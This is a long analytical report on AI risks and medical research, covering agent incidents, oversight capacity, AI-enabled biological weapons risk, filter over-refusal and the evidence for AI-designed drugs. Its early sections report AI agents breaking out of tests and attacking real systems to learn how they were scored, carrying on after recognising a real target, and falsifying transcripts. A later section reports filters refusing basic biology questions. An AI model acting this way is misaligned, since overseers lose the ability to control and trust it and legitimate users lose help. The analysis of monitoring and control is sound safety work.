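California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, a Czech news report, says the state alleges that the company admitted during an internal investigation that its agents had acted outside their limits in at least 80 cases. OpenAI disputes the suit as filed and says it has added safeguards. Investigators traced computer failures that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator to ordinary technical faults, though some people blamed AI. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found no reported evidence of malicious activity.

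### Fixable faults or a widening gap

Much of this record looks like bad engineering. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, and had left off the cyber safeguards it adds to released products. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by that partner.

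Anthropic has since improved its safeguards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The models may be improving too. According to CyberScoop, the newest of the three models in the original incidents stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In a later simulation of one incident, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions much less often than the original model, but still "at concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

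The incidents were also rare. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's figure of six runs out of the 141,006 it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate probably understates how often the models misbehave when they have the chance, because a model with no internet connection could not have attacked a real company. A better estimate would count only the runs in which the model had internet access.

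People who fear that oversight is falling behind AI's capabilities can point to how long problems went unnoticed. OpenAI's staff missed the agents' message board for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed the intrusions. One of the models, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on.

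The investigation itself was hard to oversee. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and transcripts are much less useful for control if the system can change them.

The investigators could still learn a good deal about why the agents acted, because the agents had written out their reasoning. But OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5. Two ratings from one company are too few to establish a trend, and "low" is still reassuring, but Yudkowsky and Soares would predict an increase.

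One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to have access to the models, the staff and the training data so they can look for the root causes of such incidents.

The two interpretations are compatible, since every fault found so far may be fixable and the next ones may still be harder to find. To learn whether the gap is widening, companies would have to measure what share of misbehaviour their oversight misses and whether that share rises as models improve. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws in the work of AI agents and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security officers face a similar test when images of fictitious weapons appear on their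 X-ray screens. Apollo has tested the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

### How much people still check

People review very little of what AI agents do when helping to build new models. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human reviewers see less than 0.01% of the agents' activity inside the leading companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them.

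A low figure is not alarming by itself, since a bank's auditors can catch fraud without reading every transaction if they pick the right ones. But the monitors that select what people read are also AI systems, and may have the same blind spots as the agents they monitor. If an incident produced 5,000 urgent flags, reviewers would need almost two years to read them at the current rate of 50 a week. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows whether that would be fast enough.

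People also respond more slowly than machines. In September, a monitor at OpenAI flagged a misbehaving agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Although the monitor worked well, an agent much faster than a person still had more than two and a half hours to act after it was flagged.

Pistillo and colleagues fear that this arrangement could lead to a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent helps train the next model and design its safety tests. The agent passes on its bad aims, and the tests miss them. The new model is more capable and does the same for its successor. No company has shown that this has happened, and people still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. But human approval may be a weak safeguard if the approver relies on the AI's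 advice. In one trial that the paper cites, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the amount of AI-written work could overwhelm the people overseeing it long before any of it becomes too difficult for an expert to follow. They quote an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors regularly ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. If those people couldn't, work on it would stop until they could.

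Bodkin and colleagues also considered whether control alone could justify using a powerful AI that might be misaligned. Other researchers have described how such a safety case could be structured, but "no such safety case has been demonstrated." Someone may still produce one, but for now, anyone who says that control will keep a very capable AI safe is predicting evidence that does not yet exist.

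### From hacking tests to medicine

Most of the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests or training. In July, OpenAI had asked its agents to break into software and had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks. A cancer laboratory would instead ask its AI for molecules, with the usual safeguards on. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a medical system would misbehave.

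According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test scored them, because they were looking for a way to pass tasks they could not complete honestly. Drug research has many impossible tasks too. A laboratory might ask for a compound that blocks a certain protein and passes every toxicity test, when no such compound exists. An AI that cared only about its score could get a high one by altering the test results.

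Giving AI agents an impossible task can lead them to hack, even when the task has nothing to do with hacking. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that in October, agents attacked Epoch AI's website after the research company Trajectory Labs told them to obtain answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and that Epoch AI could not confirm which model the agents used.

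If a medical AI falsified toxicity data, it could injure the volunteers in a trial and waste years of work. This harm would be serious but far from catastrophic. The laboratory could reduce the risk by keeping its original measurements where the AI can't change them.

The laboratory has less protection against faults that the developer introduced. It would probably rent a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and it could not check how that company's agents had trained or tested the model. If the misalignment cycle is a real danger, a system used to look for cancer drugs could inherit bad aims from agents that never did any medical research. The laboratory could avoid some of this risk by using a narrow program that cannot act outside its task, but it would then lose the virtual biologist on which Amodei bases his forecast.

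## The case that biological knowledge is dangerous even from an obedient AI

Suppose the cancer laboratory's AI has no hidden aims, stays within its permissions and does exactly what the staff ask. In an April 2025 talk, Nielsen argued that such an AI could still make a catastrophe more likely, because other people can use its discoveries and build similar systems without its restraints. His argument doesn't assume that an AI will escape control.

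### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen starts from the claim that any deep understanding of nature is dual use. His main example is quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter behaves at the scale of atoms. It helped produce semiconductors, new materials and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. He argues that people could not have had the benefits without the weapons. Leaving the physics undiscovered would have prevented the bomb, but also modern computers and much of modern medicine.

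He thinks medical AI has the same problem. A system that understands infection well enough to stop it also understands a lot about how to cause it. A superintelligence would speed up research in general, so along with cures it might find destructive technologies that people would have taken centuries to discover, or would never have found.

Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doesn't expect all of them to do so. He expects armed forces and many open-source programmers to want systems without such limits. Refusals are also easy to remove. He cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model, which then gave far more help with pandemic pathogens.

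Nielsen expects unrestricted systems always to be easier to build than restricted ones. Developers who want an AI to understand the world as well as possible have a clear goal and can check its answers against experiments. To make it refuse dangerous requests, they first have to decide which requests are dangerous, and people disagree about that and keep changing their minds.

He concludes that the danger lies in the power that AI confers, whether people or machines end up using it.

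### The vulnerable world

How dangerous this is depends on what remains to be discovered. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black ball only by luck.

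Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government might have tried to ban nuclear physics, but somebody would have worked out the method or leaked it, and nobody could have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. That is mostly why only nine states have nuclear weapons.

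Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first change how the world is governed. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He describes the present state of the world as a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features:

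- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, especially when their security is at stake.
- People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Nielsen asks whether there is a more extreme danger, a "recipe for ruin", meaning a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90% of people. One candidate is a sufficiently bad engineered virus. Another is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Several scientists who had been working towards mirror life publicly gave up the work in 2024 because of this danger.

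A rough calculation shows why it matters how easy such a weapon is to make. Suppose that one person in ten million would kill most of humanity if they could. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill and materials, the chance that even one of them has that wish is about one in a thousand. If AI raises the number to 100 million, about ten of them will have it. (This assumes that skilled people are as likely to have the wish as anyone else.)

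Such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

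The weak point in this argument is that nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen believes it is probably true, but says that he can't prove it and that an acquaintance he greatly respects finds it extremely unlikely. He offers fire, which anyone can start for nothing, as a counterexample to the feeling that enormous destruction can't be cheap. He quotes an estimate that Americans spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

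### What remains of the reply

The reply to the charge of inconsistency was that an AI causes harm only if it has a bad aim, a bad person uses it, or its restraints fail. Nielsen objects that the cancer laboratory's AI could add to the danger even if none of these things happened in the laboratory. The AI might discover a better way to get a treatment into human cells, and the staff would publish the method so that other doctors could use it. A hostile group could then give the paper to an AI with no restraints.

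Danger may still depend on something other than capability, but a developer who shows that its own system is aligned and controlled has shown only that this system won't directly cause a catastrophe. Nielsen compares the problem to fire safety, which required changing buildings as well as making safer matches.

A defender of the reply could say that everyone's AI needs to be safe, and that alignment research helps with that too. Nielsen thinks much of this research has backfired. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to align AI, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, which helped start the race towards superintelligence.

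Nielsen's claim that alignment work does harm seems weaker than his claim that alignment is not enough. He also says that companies will always pay for plenty of alignment work, because customers want well-behaved products. If so, the companies would probably have made their chatbots polite anyway, and a researcher who joins in speeds up the work only a little.

Another objection, from the AI researcher Steve Byrnes, is that if a single superintelligence came to dominate the world, it could stop anyone from building a rival, and its alignment would then decide almost everything. Nielsen replies that he never denied that alignment is a goal, but he regards it as a subsidiary one, a means of making superintelligence safe, and expects plenty of people to work on it anyway. If no single system dominates, he expects several parties to build superintelligences that obey different people with conflicting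 aims.

### Controlling materials instead of knowledge

Nielsen says the best objection to his scenario is that people would prevent the attack in other ways, by controlling laboratory equipment, screening orders for genetic material and using the police and intelligence services, with help from AI. The history of nuclear weapons gives this objection some support. Although knowledge of the physics spread around the world, the materials did not, and governments have kept most countries and all terrorists from getting a bomb.

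Synthetic DNA may be the closest thing biology has to a controllable material. Many laboratories order it from specialist companies, which can check both the sequence and the customer before filling an order. Bostrom suggests going further, with a few closely watched providers making all synthetic DNA, no machines on sale for making it at home, and background checks for staff in some laboratories. But DNA is much easier to make than plutonium, so determined people would find these controls easier to evade. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, identifies gaps in current American screening of DNA orders and in the federal rules on risky research.

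Another possibility is to restrict data. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to protect only the narrow band of biological data that would materially increase the potential for misuse and leave the rest open, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). This would hinder medicine relatively little. But Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose AI may increasingly be able to use published papers and free software to reconstruct what the makers of specialised biological tools have deliberately left out. Withholding information will protect people less as AI gets better at filling such gaps.

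AI can also help defenders detect outbreaks earlier and design vaccines faster. Nielsen replies that nothing guarantees a balance between attack and defence, and that some simple weapons are very hard to defend against. Defence may also fall behind because it involves steps that an attacker can skip. Both sides have to wait for cells to grow, but defenders also have to make a vaccine that is safe for nearly everyone who takes it, and test, manufacture and distribute it.

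The most general answer is that institutions adapt, and Nielsen agrees that they usually do. He mentions the treaty that protected the ozone layer, and says that for every case like asbestos or leaded petrol there are thousands of inventions whose early problems people largely overcame. He expects adaptation to keep working in the short term, and warns that people who worry about catastrophe will mostly look wrong while it does. But he worries about a sudden jump like the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the bomb would never go off.

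In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that science and AI advance gradually rather than in jumps, because each invention depends on many earlier ones, and that governments can therefore respond to dangers as they appear. However clever it was, a team in 1925 could not have built an MRI scanner, because nobody could yet supply enough liquid helium or build fast enough computers. This is a good argument against the sudden appearance of a weapon far beyond existing methods. It is less reassuring about a weapon only one or two steps beyond them, and gradual progress can still be too fast for a legislature. A report by the research organisation RAND takes a middle position, describing AI-enabled bioweapons as potentially catastrophic yet manageable and recommending nine kinds of safeguard, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against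 AI bioweapons* (2026).

### How much AI helps

Nielsen's argument is about superintelligence, but current models give some evidence of how quickly the barriers are falling. On a test of practical virology, several models did better than most expert virologists at working out why an experiment had gone wrong, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because the questions are so hard that experts with internet access averaged only 22.1% in their own specialities, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes. A model that gives good advice about an experiment may also still not enable a beginner to carry it out.

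Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted practical laboratory work. Some had help from AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, against 6.6% of those without it.

The AI gave no apparent benefit, but the trial was probably too small to detect even a doubling of the success rate. If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages come to four people in one and five in the other. The result does make it unlikely that the models of 2025 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show what newer models can do, or how much any model helps a person who already has laboratory training.

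Anthropic is more worried about trained people. In its June 2026 system card, which reports its safety tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

The anonymous biologist complains that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind such judgements. The biologist inspected a public Anthropic test of data analysis in biology and reports several errors, including mouse genes supplied for a question about a human organ. If the company's private tests are equally careless, they may exaggerate the danger or miss some of it.

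### Five cases and what experts made of them

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five groups of users whose research could have helped people develop biological weapons. Anthropic had banned their accounts, but it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

Anthropic's filters worked in two of the cases. In one, a platform let dozens of life scientists covertly use Anthropic's AI in countries where the company does not sell it. The filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a virus more dangerous. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a potential pandemic virus. The filters on stronger models confined the work to some of Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged that most of the help was clerical.

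The other three cases went largely unhindered. In one, a customer of a different reseller had the model Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The remaining two cases concerned toxins that might become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had built its filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so they let this work through by design.

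These events fit Nielsen's claim that safeguards on one system don't stop people from going elsewhere. After Anthropic banned the covert platform, its operator returned within days and changed the software to send sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 151 million such exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, and says a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without inheriting Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in this account. But the researcher who ended up with a weak model got much less help than a strong one could have given, so safeguards on the best models do limit the help people can get while those models remain ahead.

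Experts disagreed about what the scientists were doing. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus research into a weapon, but found it concerning that a military institution was doing it. In *Anthropic Park*, the virologist Wain-Hobson argues that making viruses more dangerous produces nothing useful, so the only reason to do it today is to threaten or do harm.

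Others were much calmer, and Wain-Hobson has collected their comments, though he disagrees with most of them. The virologist Kristian Andersen regards the work as basic research and worries that a company can now decide which experiments are too dangerous and shut them down. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said that no one could tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme, and that to judge that he would need to see the scientists' publications, funding and institutions. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist, saw nothing in the examples that people could not have done without AI, but he added that AI lets more people use the methods.

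Wain-Hobson considers it significant that the users hid their identities. But anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to do that to use Claude, whatever their research is for. The fifth case is harder to explain innocently, because a researcher told Claude to keep progress reports vague about which toxins and viral proteins the project involved. Koblentz's position seems the most reasonable. The cases establish that scientists doing risky work want the best AI and will go to some trouble to get it, but they provide little evidence about how close anyone is to a weapon.

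### The cost to medical research

If Anthropic can't tell whether a project is medical or military even with full access to the messages, an automatic filter is unlikely to do better. It will refuse some good research or allow some dangerous research, and usually both.

Dangerous requests are also rare, so even an accurate filter can block many more legitimate questions than dangerous ones. Imagine that a company receives a million biology questions a week, ten of them from people planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of those ten and wrongly blocks only 1% of the rest would reject about 10,000 legitimate questions. A looser filter would block fewer researchers but answer more of the ten dangerous questions.

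Pierson was not alone in complaining that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions when it was released. The anonymous biologist says the filters blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and suspects that a user's earlier interest in biology could be enough to trigger a refusal. These are individual complaints without a measured error rate, and the biologist was writing in June, soon after the release. Anthropic says it restricted a wide range of dual-use questions out of caution, because it could no longer rule out that its newest models would help with dangerous research.

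Anthropic now thinks that the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes. Filters would still block the most dangerous material for the general public. Researchers whose identity and institution the company had verified could ask about much more, and the company would keep records of their use for later investigation. Weber also wants to limit such models to trusted researchers. This would be a large improvement for the cancer laboratory, because its staff could verify their identity once instead of having their AI stall whenever an experiment involved a virus.

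A scheme like this would miss some dangerous people, because an institution's name does not reveal what its research is for. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. They would have passed an identity check and answered questions about their intentions honestly. The scheme could also exclude people who have done nothing wrong, such as a vaccine researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, or a talented student with no institution to vouch for them. And it would apply only to companies that choose to adopt it. Gounder points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily in all five cases, and that no law would have required it to.

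## The case that cures do not require the most powerful AI

The physician Emilia Javorsky doubts the assumption behind trusted-user programmes that the cancer laboratory needs the strongest general-purpose models. She directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) argues that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle in medicine, and that specialised tools already do useful work on the problems where intelligence helps. If she is right, the charge of inconsistency fails because its first premise, that curing most disease takes very capable AI, is false. People could then have many of the cures without building the systems that are hardest to control.

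### What medicine lacks

By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020. Javorsky says that approvals of new drugs stayed flat over that period, and concludes that the world already has more brilliant scientists than its laboratories can use. Neither part of this argument is very strong. American approvals have risen from about 25 new drugs a year in the 2000s to about 50 recently. Scientists can read only a tiny fraction of the new papers, so they may need more intelligence, human or artificial, to make use of them.

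Her argument about data is better. AI does well on problems that have exact rules, as chess and mathematics do, or many worked examples. Biology has no complete set of rules, so medical AI depends on examples. In 2021 the AI company DeepMind published its AlphaFold program's predictions of the shape of every protein in the human body. People had needed about 50 years to work out half of those shapes, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. But AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had recorded protein structures for decades, and nobody has built a comparable collection for cancer.

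Cancer is also hard to measure. A biopsy shows some of a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cells become resistant to a drug. Many older records are in paper notebooks or on floppy disks, and they omit details nobody thought important at the time. The chemist Derek Lowe, whom Transformer quotes, isn't sure anyone can clean them up.

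Even perfect knowledge of molecules would not be enough to cure disease. AlphaFold can help a chemist design a molecule that fits a protein, but it can't predict whether blocking that protein will help a patient. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and a tumour can send out signals that prepare distant organs before any of its cells spread there. Researchers see little of this in a dish of cells, so they use animals, but the results often don't hold in people. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that over 90% of treatments that work in mice don't help people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, cites an analysis in which 92% of drugs that worked in animals had toxicity problems in humans. That figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly half of all drugs that pass their first human safety trials, so many of the failures probably happen because the drug doesn't work.

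Javorsky adds that nobody could simulate a minute of human biology from the laws of physics, even with the whole earth covered in computer chips. Engineers design aircraft without simulating every molecule of air, so this limit matters less than it seems to. But unlike those engineers, biologists often don't know which details they can ignore.

It also takes a long time to find out whether a treatment works. People can tell a chatbot's developers within seconds whether they liked a reply, which helped companies improve chatbots quickly. To learn whether a cancer drug makes a real difference, doctors usually have to follow patients for five or six years. The COVID-19 vaccines were faster to test because symptoms appear within 7 to 10 days of exposure, and researchers had already spent a decade on the underlying technology. Some optimists reply that a superintelligence could learn from tissue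 samples, short-lived animals or bodies donated to science. It probably could, but it would still have to find out which results hold for living patients.

### Javorsky's roadmap

Some treatments fail for reasons unrelated to biology. Doctors have to use a new antibiotic sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant to it. Its maker therefore can't sell much of it and may abandon it before approval. Marcus repeats Javorsky's example of the cancer drug tanespimycin. It was difficult to produce, and further investment was hard to justify because its patent would soon expire, which a more skilled chemist could not have changed.

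AI vs Cancer's *The Roadmap Forward*, the plan that accompanies Javorsky's essay, therefore combines narrow AI with reforms to medicine. Its proposals include:

- *Better data.* A national collection would link cancer patients' genes, scans, treatments and outcomes. Researchers would also measure large numbers of healthy people for years, as the UK Biobank has done with 500,000 volunteers.
- *Earlier signals.* Researchers would look for measurements, such as blood tests, that show whether a treatment is working long before the disease has run its course.
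- *More realistic tests.* Scientists would try drugs on miniature organs that they grow from human cells, because these predict a patient's response better than mice do.
- *Payment for results.* Insurers would pay for lasting remission instead of for each dose, and a non-profit organisation would develop good drugs that nobody can sell at a profit.
- *Conditional approval.* Regulators would accept some drugs on early evidence, insist on further trials, and withdraw the drugs quickly if those trials failed.

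The roadmap ranks finding early signals as the most valuable technical problem in medicine, because they could greatly shorten trials that now take about ten years. It also acknowledges that researchers would have to follow at least one full course of a disease to confirm that a signal can be trusted, a delay that applies to narrow AI as well as to more powerful systems.

The same difficulty affects much of Javorsky's argument. If missing data would stop a superintelligence from curing cancer, it would also stop a narrow model. She gives good reasons to expect powerful AI to disappoint, but it doesn't follow that weaker AI will succeed. Her stronger claim is about where to spend money. The US National Cancer Institute had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2025, and she puts projected private spending on superintelligence in 2026 at $540 billion. However, investors who gave up on AI would not necessarily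 put their money into cancer research.

The American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, largely because fewer people smoke and doctors have become better at finding and treating some cancers. The roadmap is therefore wrong that cancer mortality has barely changed since President Nixon's campaign against the disease in the 1970s. The decline supports Javorsky's case because it happened without superintelligence.

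Marcus agrees with most of her essay but thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms. He quotes David Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says that AI models are not particularly good at biology or chemistry because they learned from human language. Marcus wants AI that can reason more deeply about both subjects. If he is right, existing tools won't be enough, and someone will have to make AI much better at biology without making it much better at everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares, who support narrow AI for medical research, must think this is possible to some extent.

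### AI-designed drugs in patients

Regulators have not yet approved any drug that AI discovered, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous tracker whose owner last checked it on 25 November 2026. CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic* reports that researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates at 69 companies in March, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Most are still in early trials. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind's work on proteins, raised $2.1 billion in May but had not given a drug to anyone by November.

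The best evidence for narrow AI tools is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used one AI program to choose the target, the protein TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to get from target to preclinical candidate. Conventional programmes often take three to six years to get from a target to a first human trial, which is a later stage than preclinical candidate.

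*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2025) reports the results of a phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned the patients to four equal groups, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Three groups took the drug for 12 weeks, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. All patients could stay on their usual medicines.

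The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups, as AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

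A difference of nearly 120 millilitres is encouraging in a disease that usually gets worse. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether anyone will live longer. Insilico has begun a phase 3 trial with about 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September.

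Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to approval. Its owner, Takeda (2026), reports that in two phase 3 trials about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo and 31% on the existing pill apremilast. Serious side effects occurred in 3% of patients taking zasocitinib and under 1% of those on placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Pill Bests BMS’ Sotyktu in Head-to-Head Psoriasis Trial* reports that the drug also did better than Sotyktu, an approved rival. Takeda says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027.

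It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. The company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and chose a target biologists already knew. An approval would be good news for people with psoriasis, but weak evidence that AI can find new ways to treat disease.

*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* repeats counts from Jayatunga and colleagues, who examined 75 AI-discovered compounds that had entered trials since 2015. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug helps patients, 4 of 10 did.

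The phase 1 result looks good beside the historical range of 40% to 65% given in *Redefining drug discovery*. The phase 2 result of 4 successes in 10 is hard to interpret, because a true success rate of 15% or 70% could plausibly produce it. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports newer figures, also from limited data, of 45% for AI companies and 29% for the whole industry. But several reviews put the industry's usual phase 2 rate at about 40%, which would make the AI companies only slightly better than average.

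Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests whether acting on a particular target treats the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore interprets the older figures to mean that AI has become good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but has not yet made it easier to pick the right target. The phase 1 success may also overstate AI's ability. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' point that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

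Better molecules alone would not help very much. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% pass phase 3. Taking the middle of that last range, the share that passes all three is:

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 0.06

About 6 drugs in 100 get through clinical trials. If AI raised the phase 1 success rate to 21 in 24 and changed nothing else, about 8 in 100 would. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead would raise the number to about 13, but that requires a better understanding of disease. Drugs that AI helped to develop can still fail in phase 2. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion Pharmaceuticals found limited efficacy in its drug REC-994, and that Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that it would not work well enough.

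### An AI that runs the experiments

Amodei could reply that all this evidence concerns the wrong kind of AI. If the data don't exist, his virtual biologist would design the experiments that produce them. This is a good answer to the objection about missing data, because people built the Protein Data Bank by hand, and a larger, faster workforce could presumably build something similar for cancer.

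A more powerful AI would only partly remove the delays caused by experiments. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biological research, which involves constant small decisions and delicate handling. The AI could instruct human staff, but it would have to work at their pace. The number of people with cancer would also still limit trials. And if each trial takes five years to measure survival, a research programme can complete only two successive rounds in a decade, however many trials it runs at once.

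Amodei accepts that trials will still take time, though he believes AI can speed them up substantially. He wants regulators to prepare for treatments that "work really well out of the blue". A trial of a drug with a large effect needs fewer patients. But Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, argues that making a drug more likely to work does not shorten the wait for proof. She and Amodei both want early signals that trials can measure in place of survival. AI could help find such signals, but the data would have to come from human trials run at today's pace.

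Amodei and his critics therefore disagree less than they seem to. His forecast already allows for slow experiments, and Javorsky is enthusiastic about AI in medicine. Someone who accepts everything she says about trials could still expect AI to produce many better drugs. These would reach patients in perhaps 10 to 15 years, which is disappointing only compared with what Amodei has promised.

### Three kinds of system

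People expect medical benefits from AI systems that differ greatly in power. A *narrow model* does one kind of task, such as predicting toxicity. A *research assistant* is a general-purpose model that analyses data and proposes experiments, while scientists make the decisions and carry out the work. An *autonomous research organisation* would be many copies of something like Amodei's virtual biologist, running entire research programmes with little supervision.

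| System | Medical gains claimed | Evidence so far | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | Earlier detection, safer molecules, some new targets | Protein structures, cancer screening, rentosertib's phase 2a trial | A good dataset and a computer; no network connection or money |
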